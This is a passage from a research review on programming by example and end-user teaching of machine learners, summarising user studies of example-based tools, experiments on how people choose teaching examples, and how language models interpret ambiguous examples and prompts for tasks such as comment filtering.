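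Users of SMARTedit, the text editor that kept a version space of possible programs, had milder complaints of the same kind. When it learned a step such as "set the font size to 12", they wanted to change the 12 themselves without giving more examples. Instructions such as "set the CharWeight to 1", which meant "make the text bold", baffled them. They would also have preferred a summary such as "delete all hyperlinks" to a series of small editing commands. The developers rebuilt SMARTedit inside a word processor but never released the feature. Lau considers poor usability the main barrier to its acceptance.

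CoScripter's plain-language steps partly addressed this. Users could edit the text of a step, so mistakes were easy to fix. But they still had to notice the mistakes, and CoScripter's users had missed scripts that went wrong. A readable program is easier to repair, but people don't necessarily read it or compare it with what happened.

Sometimes a program worked but wasn't worth the effort of using it. CoScripter users complained that finding the right script took longer than doing the task by hand, and SMARTedit began as a separate editor, which few people would open for a quick change. Early versions of Sheepdog could fail if an instant message popped up while a procedure was running. Lau counts starting, teaching and supervising the system as part of the effort of automation, and for a short task these steps can easily take more time than the automation saves.

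### Breaking a task into steps

Unlike these studies, *Toward Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction Focusing on Programming by Example* (Lee, 2017) counted users' mistakes systematically. Lee offered people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, $3 to complete six tutorials and five tasks. Of the 161 who began, 137 finished the tutorials, but only 30 finished the study. Most of the 30 knew no programming or only the basic concepts.

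Participants taught the system by filling in a table with an input at the top and the desired output at the bottom. The system could infer only one operation between consecutive rows, so anything more complicated needed extra rows for the intermediate steps. One task was to keep the words longer than two letters. Given "be, are, I, some", a participant had to add a row of word lengths (2, 3, 1, 4) and a row marking whether each length was above two (false, true, false, true) before giving the answer, "are, some".

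Lee sorted the mistakes into seven types:

| Type of mistake | Times found | Still there when the participant gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Missing steps | 92 | 30 |
| Ambiguous cases | 29 | 11 |
| Inconsistent or unsupported values | 28 | 8 |
| Unnecessary steps | 15 | 5 |
| A formula where the system expected an example | 11 | 7 |
| A wrong program in which every step had a single explanation | 3 | 2 |
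| Empty cases | 2 | 0 |

(These add up to 180, although Lee gives the total as 246.)

Missing steps were three times as common as ambiguous cases, partly because the system could learn only one operation at a time. A system that could infer longer programs would need fewer intermediate rows. Ambiguity is harder to blame on the system. In one task, participants had to teach it to keep the numbers not divisible by 4, starting with the example "1, 4, 5" becoming "1, 5". That example also fits "keep the numbers not divisible by 2". Adding a 2 to the input would distinguish the rules, since only the intended one keeps it. Eight people needed several attempts to think of this, and three of them gave up. Similarly, "1, −1" becoming "−1, 1" could mean "sort the numbers" or "reverse the list".

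Five participants entered formulas such as "Input+1" or "are>2" in cells where the system accepted only example values. They had often understood the task and were trying to state the rule they had in mind.

Lee also compared two kinds of feedback. One group learned only how many programs fit their examples. The other also got advice, such as a suggestion to add a row of true and false values. The group without advice succeeded on 45% of the main tasks, compared with 88% for the group with advice. On the hardest task, extracting the prices of cars made in 2014 or later, the group without advice averaged 29 attempts per person, compared with 7 for the other group.

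The dropout weakens that comparison, because the people who finished the less helpful version may have differed from those who finished the other one. In a follow-up experiment with 133 people and more elaborate messages, Lee found no significant effect of feedback on how far people got or how often they succeeded. Dropout also limits the list of mistakes, which comes only from people who finished. Those who quit may well have made more mistakes, or different ones.

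### Faster, but less "helpful"

A system can also work well and still fail to win people over. In *Programming by Example*, Santolucito, Goldman and colleagues (2018) asked 27 IT professionals to do three jobs twice, once with the example-based tool StriSynth and once with PowerShell, Microsoft's conventional scripting language. The jobs were to extract file names from a directory listing, move image files to a folder, and print the PDFs from a mixed list of files. StriSynth users typed an example input and the desired output, then tried the resulting function on other inputs.

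This is the best controlled of the comparisons. The researchers randomized which tool each person used first and disguised the tools as "StriSynthA" and "StriSynthB" so that nobody would favor the familiar name or try to please the developers. People were faster on average with StriSynth, significantly so for moving files and printing PDFs. But they rated PowerShell more helpful for all three jobs, and the gap was clearest for moving files.

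The participants didn't know their own times when they gave these ratings, so they may have thought PowerShell was quicker. Or they may have meant something other than speed by "helpful", which the researchers hadn't defined. Santolucito and colleagues suggest that people may have missed having familiar concepts such as variables and loops. People responsible for others' files might also prefer a script they can inspect, though the study didn't test this. The participants also weren't typical non-experts. Ten of the 27 had never used PowerShell, and this group gained the most speed from examples, but even they worked in IT.

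Paynter's participants had also preferred other tools to Familiar when they had a choice. In the last round they could use Familiar, multiple selection (selecting many items and applying one command to all of them), or both. All eight who did the calendar task or explained how they would do it chose multiple selection, and only three also used Familiar. In the image task, everyone used Familiar to save files in the new format, which nothing else could automate. Apart from that step and the ones next to it, they used multiple selection for 19 subtasks and Familiar for one.

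Lee found more evenly split results in an earlier experiment with a tool for customizing web pages. People solved small problems either by giving examples or by choosing an operation and its settings directly. On the six problems that needed several operations, giving examples took about a third to half as long as choosing the operations directly. Neither method had a consistent advantage on the single-operation problems, and one participant asked why anyone should type out the correct results when it was easy to program them.

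### Four kinds of failure

Most of these failures involve ambiguity, overgeneralization, users misreading what the system has done, or repairs that take a lot of work. Ambiguity and overgeneralization overlap, since a system that applies a rule too broadly has usually chosen the wrong one of several rules that fit the examples. For instance, Turvy's rule about the first colon fit the first two entries, which had one author each, but Turvy then applied it to an entry with several authors.

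Another case is Metamouse, an earlier system of Maulsby's that learned repetitive drawing tasks by detecting which objects touched. Maulsby and Witten's *An Instructible Agent for Programming by Demonstration* reports that when Metamouse was allowed to treat partly matching actions as the same, it overgeneralized and made false predictions unless it also took into account the actions before and after. To reduce overgeneralization, the final version required an exact match on the features it treated as important. This made more work for users, who had to draw extra lines to make their intentions visible, such as a spacer to show how far apart two boxes should be.

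Metamouse could also mislead its users about what it had learned. It marked each contact between objects as important or incidental, and the user could change the mark. But if an object from an "incidental" contact turned out to matter in a later step, Metamouse reclassified the contact as important without telling the user, even if the user had marked it incidental.

| Failure | Examples | Evidence |
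|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Not divisible by 4" or "not divisible by 2"; "88" as fixed text | Lee's count of mistakes by 30 people; a Turvy transcript |
| Overgeneralization | Turvy's surname rule; partial matching in Metamouse | A difficulty planted in the test data; the designers' pilot |
| Misread system state | Sixty uploads in Familiar; CoScripter's reports of success | One participant out of ten; Lau's observations, without numbers |
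| Costly repair | Retraining Sheepdog; 29 attempts at Lee's hardest task | Lau's observations; a comparison with heavy dropout |

There is surprisingly little evidence here of overgeneralization, a common worry. Several of the best-documented errors were rules that were too narrow. Turvy would have typed "88" in every heading and looked only for the word "van", and the Familiar user's program kept uploading one file when he wanted all of them. In Lee's study, the system asked for more examples when several programs fit, so ambiguity mostly left people stuck and seldom produced a wrong program. The system's design determines whether an ambiguous example leads to a rule that is too broad, a rule that is too narrow or a request for help.

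The controlled comparisons mainly address questions other than what went wrong. StriSynth's covers speed and perceived helpfulness, and Lee's covers speed and feedback. Paynter used a fixed sequence of tasks, which makes the results easier to interpret than informal comments, but each participant used Familiar just before choosing between the tools. Cypher and Maulsby observed a handful of people closely. Lau drew on user studies and informal feedback but didn't report how many people had each problem, so it's unclear how many "few users" means.

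None of the studies measured how often people fail to notice that a system has learned the wrong thing, which matters a great deal if their corrections are supposed to keep it in check. Lau's remark, the man with the sixty uploads, and the three Eager users who clicked at once only hint that people miss such errors. Other users' comments suggest they would watch closely. Turvy's users thought it foolish to leave the system alone, and the Sheepdog administrators feared for their clients' disks. They may have been right that the systems needed watching, but we don't know whether they would have kept watching after a hundred correct steps.

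### Where examples worked

The clearest success is text completion in spreadsheets. Lee and Santolucito and colleagues both cite Excel's Flash Fill as an example of programming by example in a commercial product. Its release shows that the method was useful enough to ship, but not how many wrong entries people leave in their columns.

Flash Fill's standard use, extracting surnames from full names, is very similar to the task that gave Kate so much trouble. "Kurt van Lehn" is just as ambiguous in a spreadsheet as in a bibliography, but in a spreadsheet the full name can appear next to the extracted surname, so anyone who reads that row can see that "Lehn" is incomplete. The result is a short piece of text, the person knows what it should be, and the original column is still there if the result is wrong. An administrator has none of these advantages when a client's disk goes blank.

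Two experienced users in Paynter's study preferred Excel's older AutoFill feature to Familiar because they knew what data it would enter and where it would stop. AutoFill continues a series when the user drags a selection over more cells. It shows only the starting values, the last cell and the value that will go there, but with a simple series that was enough for people to predict the rest. Eager's highlights showed only the next step, so users couldn't see what the last one would be.

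In the easy tasks, the user's idea also tended to match something the system could detect. Turvy could learn about journal titles from one demonstration because the titles were underlined. SMARTedit did well on regular, repetitive edits, and Cypher thought Eager succeeded partly because it attempted only a limited range of tasks. But many useful tasks fall outside such a range. Paynter collected 17 repetitive tasks from users, earlier research and other sources, and Familiar could automate five of them with the applications available. Seven of the others needed applications that didn't exist or lacked some feature, and Familiar couldn't have learned most of those seven anyway.

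Unlike Cypher's participants, Paynter's didn't complain of losing control. Paynter thinks this was because they already knew the spreadsheet, had done the tedious version of each task by hand, and could decide whether to use Familiar. This is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group without these advantages.

Nearly everyone agreed that examples are most worthwhile when the task is long, but the results of long tasks are also harder to check. Someone can check every row in a column of twenty names, though a column that short is hardly worth automating. Automating five thousand names would save hours, but almost nobody will read down to row 3,412 to check how "van Lehn" was handled. One of Lee's participants preferred to set up the operation directly for larger data sets, because the example-based version might produce incorrect solutions.

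## Do non-experts choose examples that teach what they mean?

Several people in Lee's study struggled to think of the one extra number that would have made their example unambiguous. Two well-chosen examples can make clear which rule the teacher means, as the moderator's two comments did, but the teacher has to think of them. Researchers have tested whether people do this by giving them something to teach and recording which examples they choose.

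### Starting with the clearest case

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant laid out photographs of everyday objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. They then held up as few photographs as they thought necessary and told the robot the label for each one. The robot only turned its head to follow movement and learned nothing, but the participants didn't know that.

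A learner that only has to find the cutoff on the graspability scale needs two cards, one from just above it and one from just below. People used about eight on average, and nobody started near the cutoff. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable and six with the least graspable. When the researchers asked why they hadn't started near the cutoff, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

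Three participants, all in the group that could explain their choices in their own words, never showed an ungraspable object. Khan and colleagues suspect these participants felt they had already described the rule. A learner trained only on their examples would have no evidence against "everything is graspable".

Starting with clear cases makes sense for a pupil who doesn't yet know which feature matters. Khan and colleagues modeled a pupil who considers one feature at a time and picks at random among the cutoffs that fit. Suppose the true cutoff is halfway along a scale from 0 to 1, and the pupil has seen one graspable object at position *a* and one ungraspable object at position *b*. If the two objects also differ by a total of *c* on irrelevant features such as color, the pupil's expected error is

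[(*a* − ½)² + (½ − *b*)² + *c*] / [2(*a* − *b* + *c*)].

With no irrelevant features (*c* = 0), two objects from the ends of the scale leave an error of 25%, while two objects beside the cutoff leave almost none. When the objects also differ by a third of the scale on each of three irrelevant features (*c* = 1), the pair from the ends leaves an error of 37.5%, and the pair beside the cutoff leaves 50%, which is no better than guessing. The two objects beside the cutoff are almost equally graspable, so the pupil is nearly certain to settle on some other difference between them.

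Real pupils also seem to benefit from seeing clear examples first. Khan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Japanese listeners learned to tell the English "r" from "l" better when they first heard exaggerated versions of the sounds. Clear examples teach a pupil what to attend to, and harder ones can then show where the boundary between the categories is. If the teacher stops after the clear examples, a literal learner can still put the boundary almost anywhere between them.

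### Step-by-step instructions

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, tested whether instructions would help people teach machine learners better. They recruited 160 people on Mechanical Turk to teach a simulated robot a type of cartoon face. An "angry face", for example, had raised outer brows and a downturned mouth, and up to 14 other features didn't matter. The robot kept track of every rule consistent with the examples so far (its "version space") and answered "Not sure" unless all of those rules gave the same answer.

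Half the participants heard only that the best teacher would earn extra pay. The other half received a procedure:

1. Show one angry face.
2. Change every feature that doesn't matter, all at once, and show the result.
3. Change one feature that does matter, and show this face as *not* angry.
4. Change that feature back, and repeat step 3 for each of the others that matter.

For the angry face, this takes four examples. Many people who weren't given the procedure changed one feature at a time, which would take 14 examples to complete step 2. They may have been teaching as they would teach a human, who would struggle to track 14 changes at once.

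Only 17 of the 80 people without instructions ever ruled out all the wrong rules, compared with 41 of the 80 with instructions. After the minimum number of examples, the robot's average accuracy was 39% without instructions and 82% with them. This is a large gain for a few lines of text, but nearly half of the instructed teachers still left more than one rule possible. Of the instructed teachers, 57 reported no problems with the procedure but only 17 followed it perfectly, so at least 40 made mistakes without reporting any difficulty. Near misses were the hardest part, because people had to restore the earlier face and remember which features they had already changed.

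Cakmak and Thomaz also gave 40 more people looser advice, which was to vary the angry faces and make the other faces almost angry. This helped less than the procedure, partly because people didn't know when to stop.

The researchers gave all of these teachers the rule in terms the robot could use and highlighted the features that mattered, which is help the property manager lacks. Turvy's users had no list of relevant features, and they seldom pointed out the ones Turvy needed.

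### The plants that growers left out

People who know a task well might choose examples that cover it better. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, recruited 36 plant nursery workers who knew about sorting plants but had no background in robotics. The workers guided a robot arm by hand to pick plants out of a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. The robot could generalize from the demonstrated positions to others in the tray, so the workers had to judge which positions they still needed to demonstrate. Each worker taught the task three times, for up to 15 minutes each time.

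The four groups differed in what they saw the robot do while they were teaching.

| What the robot did during teaching | Plants left uncovered | Redundant demonstrations | Wrong plant demonstrated | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 499 | 54 | 4 | 12.8% |
| Repeated the last plant shown | 619 | 51 | 0 | 13.9% |
| Tried plants the teacher picked | 485 | 39 | 3 | 15.3% |
| Tried the four corners and the center | 827 | 6 | 3 | 23.5% |

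A plant counts as uncovered if the worker never demonstrated it and the robot couldn't handle it by generalizing. If the totals include all three sessions, each group could have left at most 2,700 plants uncovered, so uncovered plants made up between 18% and 31% of the task. Workers made far fewer outright mistakes. Across the four groups, they gave 150 demonstrations that taught the robot little or nothing new and only ten for the wrong plant.

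The group that watched the robot try the corners and the center had the highest efficiency but also left the most plants uncovered. Efficiency here means the share of the tray the robot could handle divided by the number of demonstrations, so a teacher can score well by giving a few useful demonstrations and stopping too soon. Some may have overestimated what the robot had learned. They also had less time to teach, since five test picks at about 25 seconds each used up two minutes after every demonstration. (Sena and Howard describe this group's result as a 169% improvement, but it was about 1.7 times the average of the other groups, or roughly 70% better.)

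Workers who could choose which plants to test did little better than those who saw nothing. Choosing a revealing test is much like choosing a revealing example, and being able to run tests didn't solve that problem for them.

### Would it help to explain the learner?

These people may have taught badly only because nobody had told them how the learner worked. In another of Cakmak and Thomaz's experiments, forty people taught a robot to recognize polar bears by choosing from 50 photographs. The researchers told all of them that the robot judged a picture by its colors and where they appeared, and also advised half of them to choose pictures that were easy to confuse.

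The people without this advice still relied heavily on a few typical polar bears, even though they knew about the colors. Those with the advice chose more pictures of other animals in snow and of seals against blue water. After five examples their robots were significantly more accurate, though both groups ended up close to perfect because there were few pictures. The advised group also favored one picture of a panda, which resembles a polar bear to a person but not to a system that compares colors.

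Knowing what the robot looked at wasn't enough for people to choose good examples, and advice about which examples to show it helped more. A fuller explanation might have worked better, since nobody told the participants how the robot compared one picture with another. Cakmak and Thomaz believe that explaining how the learner works can improve people's teaching, but they expect it to take a lot of time and effort in cases like these. People would still have to work out the best examples from the explanation, which is hard even for a theoretician.

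Practice can improve other parts of teaching. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) ran two experiments with 32 novices each, in which half the participants saw an arrow after each demonstration showing what they should have done. In the first experiment, the trained group's teaching error fell by about 69% over the training, while the other group's barely changed. Training also led to an average improvement of 64% across the study in teaching a skill it hadn't covered. But the researchers picked the situations themselves, partly because earlier work had found that people struggle to do so, and they didn't test whether participants could choose what to demonstrate. The arrows also depended on knowing the right answer in advance.

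*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found in two experiments that people perform a task differently when they mean to teach it, and that even standard learning algorithms learn better from these demonstrations. A recording made to teach may therefore be more useful than a log of someone's ordinary work. But Hedlund-Botti, Schrum and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier research had not yet shown that people can give good enough demonstrations in new kinds of task without first learning a strategy for each one. It's unclear what that strategy would be for a language model, because nobody can list the rules the model might infer.

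### Teachers who haven't decided yet

All of these teachers knew what they were supposed to teach, but in practice people often work out what they want while giving examples. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this "concept evolution". Someone labeling web pages as travel-related might accept the first page selling suitcases, then see a dozen more and decide that shops don't count. Her labels would then contradict each other, even though each one matched her standard at the time.

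*better machine learning through data*, a set of slides about the same technique, reports a test in which nine machine-learning experts labeled 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave the same label 81.7% of the time and changed their answer on about 37 pages. Careless slips could explain some of the changes, but slips should go in both directions about equally. For six of the nine experts, a statistical test showed that the changes went more in one direction than the other, which suggests that their idea of the category had shifted. Since these were experts, the problem isn't simply a lack of training.

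Other kinds of labeling have the same problem. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), annotators gave inconsistent answers over time on four language tasks, and a review of the field found that researchers rarely check for this. Shankar and colleagues (2024) described people who revised their criteria while grading language model outputs.

As a remedy, Kulesza and colleagues let people sort the items under each label into groups and tag the groups. The suitcase shops would have their own group, which should make them easier to find again if the person labeling changed their mind. People labeled more consistently this way than with ordinary labeling.

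### Prompting in the dark

*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) studied people who were refining their instructions to a language model and their own standards at the same time. The 20 participants were nearly all graduate students. Most used language models every day, but only five had used one to label data. Each participant wrote rules telling GPT-4o how to rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale, and could add examples. The ratings were meant to match the participant's own judgment, so there was no official answer to check them against.

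Participants looked at the model's labels and revised their prompts at least four times. Afterward they rated 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers scored each version of the prompt against those ratings.

The revisions barely improved average accuracy, which went from 54.2% with the first prompt to 55.3% after the fourth revision, a gain of about half a tweet out of 50. Nine people's prompts improved, ten got worse and one stayed the same. Yet participants rated the tool an average of 6.4 out of 7 for helping them improve their prompts.

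Participants who saw 50 labeled tweets per round improved more often (six of ten) than those who saw ten (three of ten). Showing people the model's explanations for its labels didn't seem to help. Two of the eight people who used the explanations improved, compared with seven of the twelve who didn't use them. The groups were small, and in both comparisons the group that improved more often had started with lower accuracy, so it had more room to improve.

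People who saw the explanations also agreed more with one another when they rated tweets by hand. He et al. suspect that the model was shifting people's judgments toward its own. If so, some of the apparent success in teaching the model could be people coming to agree with it.

Poor prompt-writing may not explain these results, because an automatic prompt optimizer given the participants' own examples (about ten each by the fourth revision) didn't reliably do better. The scoring was also strict, since "positive" instead of "extremely positive" counted as wrong. Each person rated the 50 tweets only once, so someone who would rate them differently next week couldn't get a perfect score from any prompt. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably follow the rules better, but it couldn't follow a preference that the person hadn't formed yet.

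He and colleagues recommend labeling 50 to 100 items by hand before writing any prompts. Those labels may need revising later, but they give people a way to see whether a change has made things worse.

### When do more examples help?

Suppose the property manager's assistant sends a cheerful two-sentence reply to the tenant who smells gas. The manager may have rewritten only replies to routine requests, so her examples were correct but didn't show how to handle emergencies. She may have rewritten an urgent reply in a hurry and deleted the emergency number by mistake. Or she may never have considered whether urgent replies should be short until she saw this one.

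If her examples were uninformative, adding one that shows an urgent reply could fix the problem, but adding ten more routine rewrites would not. The nursery workers' 150 redundant demonstrations suggest that people can easily supply more of the same. She could keep her habits from influencing which examples she picks by correcting replies drawn at random from her inbox. But if one email in 200 is an emergency, a random sample of 50 has a 78% chance of containing none.

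If the teacher gave a wrong example by mistake, more correct examples can outweigh it, but only in a system that allows for errors. A strict version space drops every rule that conflicts with any example, so it has already discarded the right one. Finding and deleting the bad example is usually quicker, and replaying each example immediately may help people spot mistakes. The nursery workers who watched the robot repeat each demonstration were the only group that never demonstrated the wrong plant.

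If she hadn't decided on a standard, more examples can't outweigh the old ones in the same way, because she meant all of them. Seeing more cases may help her decide, but she then has to revise her earlier corrections, or the assistant will learn from a mixture of her old and new standards.

The assistant can't tell from two conflicting corrections alone whether the user made a mistake or changed her mind. If the later correction was a mistake, the assistant should keep following the earlier one. If she changed her mind, it should switch to the later one. The surest way to find out is to ask her.

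## How much of the ambiguity do language models remove?

Turvy could find the word before a colon but had no concept of a surname, so it didn't help when Kate explained that "van Lehn" was one. A language model has been trained on text containing many names with "van" or "de" in them, so it would probably select the whole surname without clarification. Kate's examples would be just as ambiguous, but the model would treat some rules as far more likely than others before seeing them.

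Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much this can matter. Once a learner has seen some examples, the probability of a rule is proportional to

P(rule) × P(examples | rule),

where the first term is the rule's probability before any examples and the second is how likely the examples would be if the rule were right. The moderator's first two removed comments both contained an insult and profanity, and they left her filter with four equally likely rules if the examples were arbitrary. Suppose the filter had instead started with "remove insults" ten times as likely as any other rule, because that is what people usually want from such a filter. The same two comments would then give "remove insults" a probability of 10/13, or 0.77.

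Another moderator, who doesn't mind insults but can't stand swearing, might remove the same two comments. Her rule would have a probability of only 0.08, a tenth of the probability of "remove insults". Neither moderator chose these odds or can see them. Next she removes a comment that contains profanity and no insult. In a strict version space, that would eliminate "remove insults". But if the filter assumes that one label in ten is wrong, the comment multiplies the odds of her rule against "remove insults" by only nine, which leaves "remove insults" slightly ahead. She needs to remove a second such comment before her rule becomes the more likely one.

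A language model doesn't keep a list of rules like this, so it is hard to see which rules it favors. Researchers have had to infer this by giving a model examples that fit two rules and then testing it on cases where the rules give different answers.

### Which rule does a model choose?

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which of two features two versions of GPT-3 would follow when the examples fit both. They put 16 labeled texts in the prompt. In one case, every text labeled 1 was a positive movie review and every text labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could stand for sentiment or topic. They then tested the models on texts where the two features implied different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews, with 1,200 texts for each pair of features. A model with no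 preference would follow each feature half the time.

Both versions strongly favored sentiment over alternatives such as the review's length or whether it contained the word "food". They differed on tasks about pairs of sentences, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The basic version tended to rely on superficial features, while the version OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions relied on meaning. So two people could have given the same 16 examples to two versions of the same product and taught them different rules, probably because of training neither person knew about.

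On toxic comments, the case closest to the moderator's, neither version clearly favored one distinction over the other. If her toxic examples all happened to mention one religion and her harmless ones another, she could have taught the model to separate comments by either toxicity or religion.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward the less expected feature. The table shows the share of test texts on which the instruction-trained version followed the intended feature. The last two columns are for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the intended feature was either the source of the text (government documents or fiction) or whether the second sentence was longer than the first.

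| What the prompt included | Average over all features | Source of the text | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ambiguous examples | 30.5% | 28.7% | 27.3% |
| Labels that named the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 54.9% | 95.5% | 22.8% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 54.7% | 70.7% | 34.1% |
| An explanation after each example | 64.3% | 76.4% | 53.8% |
| 8 of the 16 examples fit only the intended feature | 51.6% | 66.0% | 40.1% |

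Any one of the eight examples in the last row would have eliminated the unintended rule from a version space, yet on average the model still followed that rule on nearly half of the tests. Telling the model in words which feature to use worked about as well. When that feature was length, neither method got the model to use it on even half of the tests.

Si and colleagues ran these tests in January 2023, and current models may not ignore a plain instruction so often. The experiment is more useful for showing that the effect of examples depends on the model's existing tendencies. When those are strong, a few counterexamples may not be enough to override them.

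Newer research suggests that one of these expectations is a preference for simple rules. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on strings of ones and zeros with answers that fit both a simple rule (copy the first digit) and a more complex one (take the majority of the second, fourth and fifth digits). GPT-4 consistently copied the first digit.

They also trained small models from scratch on sequences in which each symbol depended either on the previous one or on the previous three. With two possible symbols, describing the first kind of sequence takes two numbers and describing the second takes eight. The longer description can exactly match the shorter one, so a sequence of the first kind fits both. The trained models still used the simpler pattern when it was enough and the longer one when the sequence required it. Deora and colleagues explain this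 in much the same way as the size principle, with the more flexible family of rules replacing the broader rule.

A preference for simple rules usually helps, but exceptions make a rule more complicated. "Shorten every reply" is simpler than "shorten every reply except in an emergency", and the property manager's three rewrites fit both. Deora and colleagues didn't test anything like her emails. If the same preference applies there, it would favor the overly broad rule, and she would be relying on some other expectation, such as that a gas leak is urgent, to counteract it.

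Choosing good examples still improves accuracy with much larger models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports an experiment on two tasks with models of 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers prepared ten examples that several rules could explain and ten that came closer to identifying a single rule, then put two, four or eight from one set in the prompt. Both models were more accurate with the less ambiguous examples, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples, which suggests that extra examples do not make up for ambiguity.

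A mistaken example can still mislead a language model, too. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), models had to work out an arithmetic operation from several worked examples, one of which the researchers had corrupted. That one example could turn a right answer into a wrong one, and its effect depended on its position in the list. The researchers speculate that the models represent both rules but sometimes fail to settle on the right one. A mistake in a version space is worse in one way, because it permanently eliminates the intended rule. But the order of the examples doesn't affect the final version space, so a teacher using SMARTedit didn't have to worry about how she arranged them.

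### Three ways to teach a comment filter

All of these experiments used examples that researchers had constructed. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, looked at what people manage by themselves. They recruited 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates, and asked them to imagine that their YouTube videos about gun control had gone viral. Each participant first marked 100 real comments "Keep" or "Remove" according to their own taste. They then had 15 minutes with each of three tools, in varying order, to build a filter that would make the same decisions:

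- With the labeling tool, they marked more comments, and a conventional machine-learning program learned from the marks. The tool kept choosing comments that the program was least sure about.
- With the rule tool, they listed words and phrases that should or shouldn't appear, and the tool suggested synonyms and caught variant spellings.
- With the prompting tool, they described in ordinary language what they wanted removed, and could add examples. A 2023 version of GPT-4 applied the description.

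Wang and colleagues scored each filter on the 100 comments the participant had marked at the start. The table shows how much better or worse the prompt-based filters did on average after 15 minutes. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Measure | What it means here | Prompts compared with labels | Prompts compared with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all comments handled correctly | −0.003 | +0.001 |
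| Precision | Share of removed comments that the person wanted removed | +0.074 | −0.023 |
| Recall | Share of unwanted comments that the filter removed | +0.205* | +0.232* |
| F1 | Precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) combined, as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) | +0.141* | +0.105* |

Accuracy can be misleading here. Participants wanted to keep about 65 of the 100 comments on average, so a filter that removed nothing would be about 65% accurate. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a filter with perfect precision that catches only a tenth of the unwanted comments has an F1 of 0.18.

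The large gain in recall seems to have come with more wrongly removed comments. With about 35 unwanted comments per person, an extra 0.205 in recall means the prompt-based filters caught about seven more of them than the label-based filters did. That alone would have raised accuracy by about seven points. Accuracy didn't rise at all, so the prompt-based filters must also have removed roughly seven more comments that people wanted to keep. These counts are approximate because the number of unwanted comments varied from person to person. Someone who never wants to see abuse may be happy with that trade, and one participant said that a filter that was too narrow would be far worse than one that was too broad. Another worried more about ending up in an echo chamber.

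The prompt-based filters also stopped improving early, reaching 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average. Recall took seven minutes to reach 95% of its best, while precision rose slightly in the first two minutes, dipped and then stayed flat. One reason was that people found it more demanding to narrow their existing categories of unwanted comment, and tended to add new ones instead. Adding categories can raise recall, but the filter still removes the same harmless comments.

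Participants who did try to narrow their prompts often struggled. One wanted to remove serious attacks on people but keep milder ones, such as calling someone a fool, and couldn't get the model to distinguish them. Another couldn't get it to separate threats from ordinary uses of "shoot" and "kill". A third asked it to remove harmful descriptions, and it removed "Jessica is the best". In each case the model had a general concept of an insult or a threat, which Turvy never could have had, but it didn't separate what to remove from what to keep in the way the participant wanted.

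Several participants responded by going back to older methods. Some listed forbidden words so that the model wouldn't generalize beyond them, and four pasted more than five example comments into their prompts. This didn't always work either, and one participant who pasted in a comment she wanted gone complained that "it still wouldn't remove it". Unlike a filter that uses a version space, a language model can misclassify the examples it was given.

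One participant who used the labeling tool raised an old worry about learning from examples. She asked, "What if all the comments happened to have [the word] Texas", so that the filter learned to remove anything about Texas. This could easily happen in a set of comments about gun control, and the person labeling them wouldn't know, because the tool didn't display the filter's predictions. (Wang and colleagues had left them out after people in their pilot studies found them confusing.) With a prompt, the same participant could have said what she meant, and Texas would probably never have come up. That is an improvement, but it comes from being able to use words and doesn't show that examples have become less ambiguous.

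The comparison can't separate the effect of the teaching method from the effect of the learner, because only the prompting tool used a language model to decide which comments to remove. A language model given the same labeled comments might have guessed that the insults mattered and Texas didn't. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they paired each method with its most common kind of software and didn't test other combinations. Writing prompts for GPT-4 therefore produced higher recall than labeling comments for a simpler program, but this doesn't establish that instructions work better than examples in general.

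When participants ranked the tools for use in real life, no tool ranked significantly higher than the others. They found labeling less frustrating and less demanding than the other two, and some preferred it because they could recognize an unwanted comment but couldn't put the reason into words. Others preferred rules for avoiding a specific topic, such as a bombing that had affected them personally, because they could see exactly what the filter would remove.

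### Judging a prompt from one case

Participants in Wang and colleagues' study looked at an average of 53 comments while writing prompts, compared with 133 while labeling and 127 while writing rules. Seeing fewer comments helps people who want to avoid reading abuse, but it also gave participants fewer chances to notice the filter removing harmless comments.

In the earliest studies, people were already checking their prompts too little. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, watched people without AI expertise design prompts for a chatbot. The participants worked opportunistically, fixing whatever had just gone wrong, and tended to generalize from a single case. If a change to the prompt fixed one conversation, they assumed it would work in general, and if it failed once, they might give up on an approach that would usually have worked.

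The participants who used GPT-4 to filter comments did something similar when they picked out a few misclassified comments and adjusted their prompts until the model got those right. The prompt then fits the cases they have already seen, but they learn little about how it handles the rest. Some people also still write vague prompts despite practice with chatbots. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) designed a 45-minute lesson for people who struggle to tell a model clearly what they want.

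### Demonstrations with a language model to interpret them

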